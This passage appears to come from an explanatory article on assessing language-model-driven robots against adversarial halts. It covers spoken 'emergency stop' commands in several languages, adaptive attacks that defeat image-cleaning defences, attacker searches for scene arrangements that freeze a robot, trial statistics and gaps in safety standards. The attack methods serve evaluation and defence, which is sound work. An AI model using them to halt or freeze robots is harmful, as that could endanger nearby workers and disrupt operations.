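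Speech tests should cover more languages than the staff speak. Steinberg and Gal found that, without a defence, an order in Chinese to stop immediately halted Qwen3-VL in up to 100% of trials and InternVL3.5 in up to 81.3%. Both models come from Chinese developers. The English words "emergency stop" halted Gemini in up to 100% of trials and GPT-5 Nano in up to 89.6%. A German warehouse that tested only German warnings could miss the most effective ones.

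Test runs should include real hazards as well as false warnings, because otherwise a defence that makes the robot ignore every warning would score well. Suppose a new prompt reduces halts caused by false warnings from 90 to 12 in 300 trials, but also reduces responses to real warnings from 294 to 180 in 300. An assessor who looked only at the false warnings would approve the prompt, even though it makes the robot miss another 114 hazards.

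Attackers who know a defence can often get around it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* reports a test of twelve simple ways to clean an image, including compression and added noise, against an attack that pushes work onto a remote server. Once the attackers had adapted, at least 99.8% of the work still went to the server with each of the twelve. The same survey reports that detectors meant to catch prompts that make a model reason at length missed more than 98% of them. Testing a defence only against old attacks may therefore prove very little.

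### What 300 trials without a freeze can show

Suppose the robot doesn't freeze once in 300 independent trials. If its true freeze rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A robot that does 500 tasks a day could therefore still freeze about five times a day. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a freeze. A single freeze in the original 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

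The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Three hundred camera frames from one task are closer to one independent trial than to 300. A result from a workshop in daylight is weak evidence of how the robot will perform on the night shift.

It also gives no bound on the freeze rate when an attacker searches for failures. Suppose one arrangement of objects in 10,000 freezes the robot. A test of 300 random arrangements would miss it 97% of the time. An attacker with a copy of the policy could try 30,000 arrangements in simulation, expect to find about three that work, and use one of them every day. The freeze rate under attack would be close to 100%, even though the test result was correct.

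Lorenz and colleagues point out that attacking a model can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that it has none. A certifier can rule out some weaknesses for a given input and changes up to a given size. No such limit applies to objects in the scene or spoken warnings, so testers can report only how hard they searched: who attacked, what access they had, how many attempts they made and how long they took.

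### What standards and rules require

Robot standards regulate how a machine stops in much more detail than what happens when an attacker stops it. Steinberg and Gal found that neither ISO 10218 nor ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, addresses attacks that exploit what a language model understands. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 does include requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety, but a manufacturer could meet such requirements by securing the network and still sell a robot that an attacker can halt with a loudspeaker.

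The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, goes further. Where the risks call for it, control systems will have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. This seems to cover an attack that makes a robot halt and drop a part on someone, but probably not one that only stops work in a warehouse, because the rule is there to protect people from danger.

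Rules that call for a fallback don't necessarily prevent an attacker from triggering it deliberately. Lorenz and colleagues attacked the combination of a model, a verifier and a fallback, and they note that EU guidelines and legislation have adopted this combination. An assessor should therefore ask for results from tests that deliberately trigger the fallback, even where no rule requires them.

After the December blackout, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting rules to make sure remote drivers for robotaxis "meet high standards for safety, accountability and responsiveness", according to the Cyprus Mail. A rule on responsiveness would be most useful if it applied when hundreds of cars need help at once, since a company can easily meet a target when only one does.
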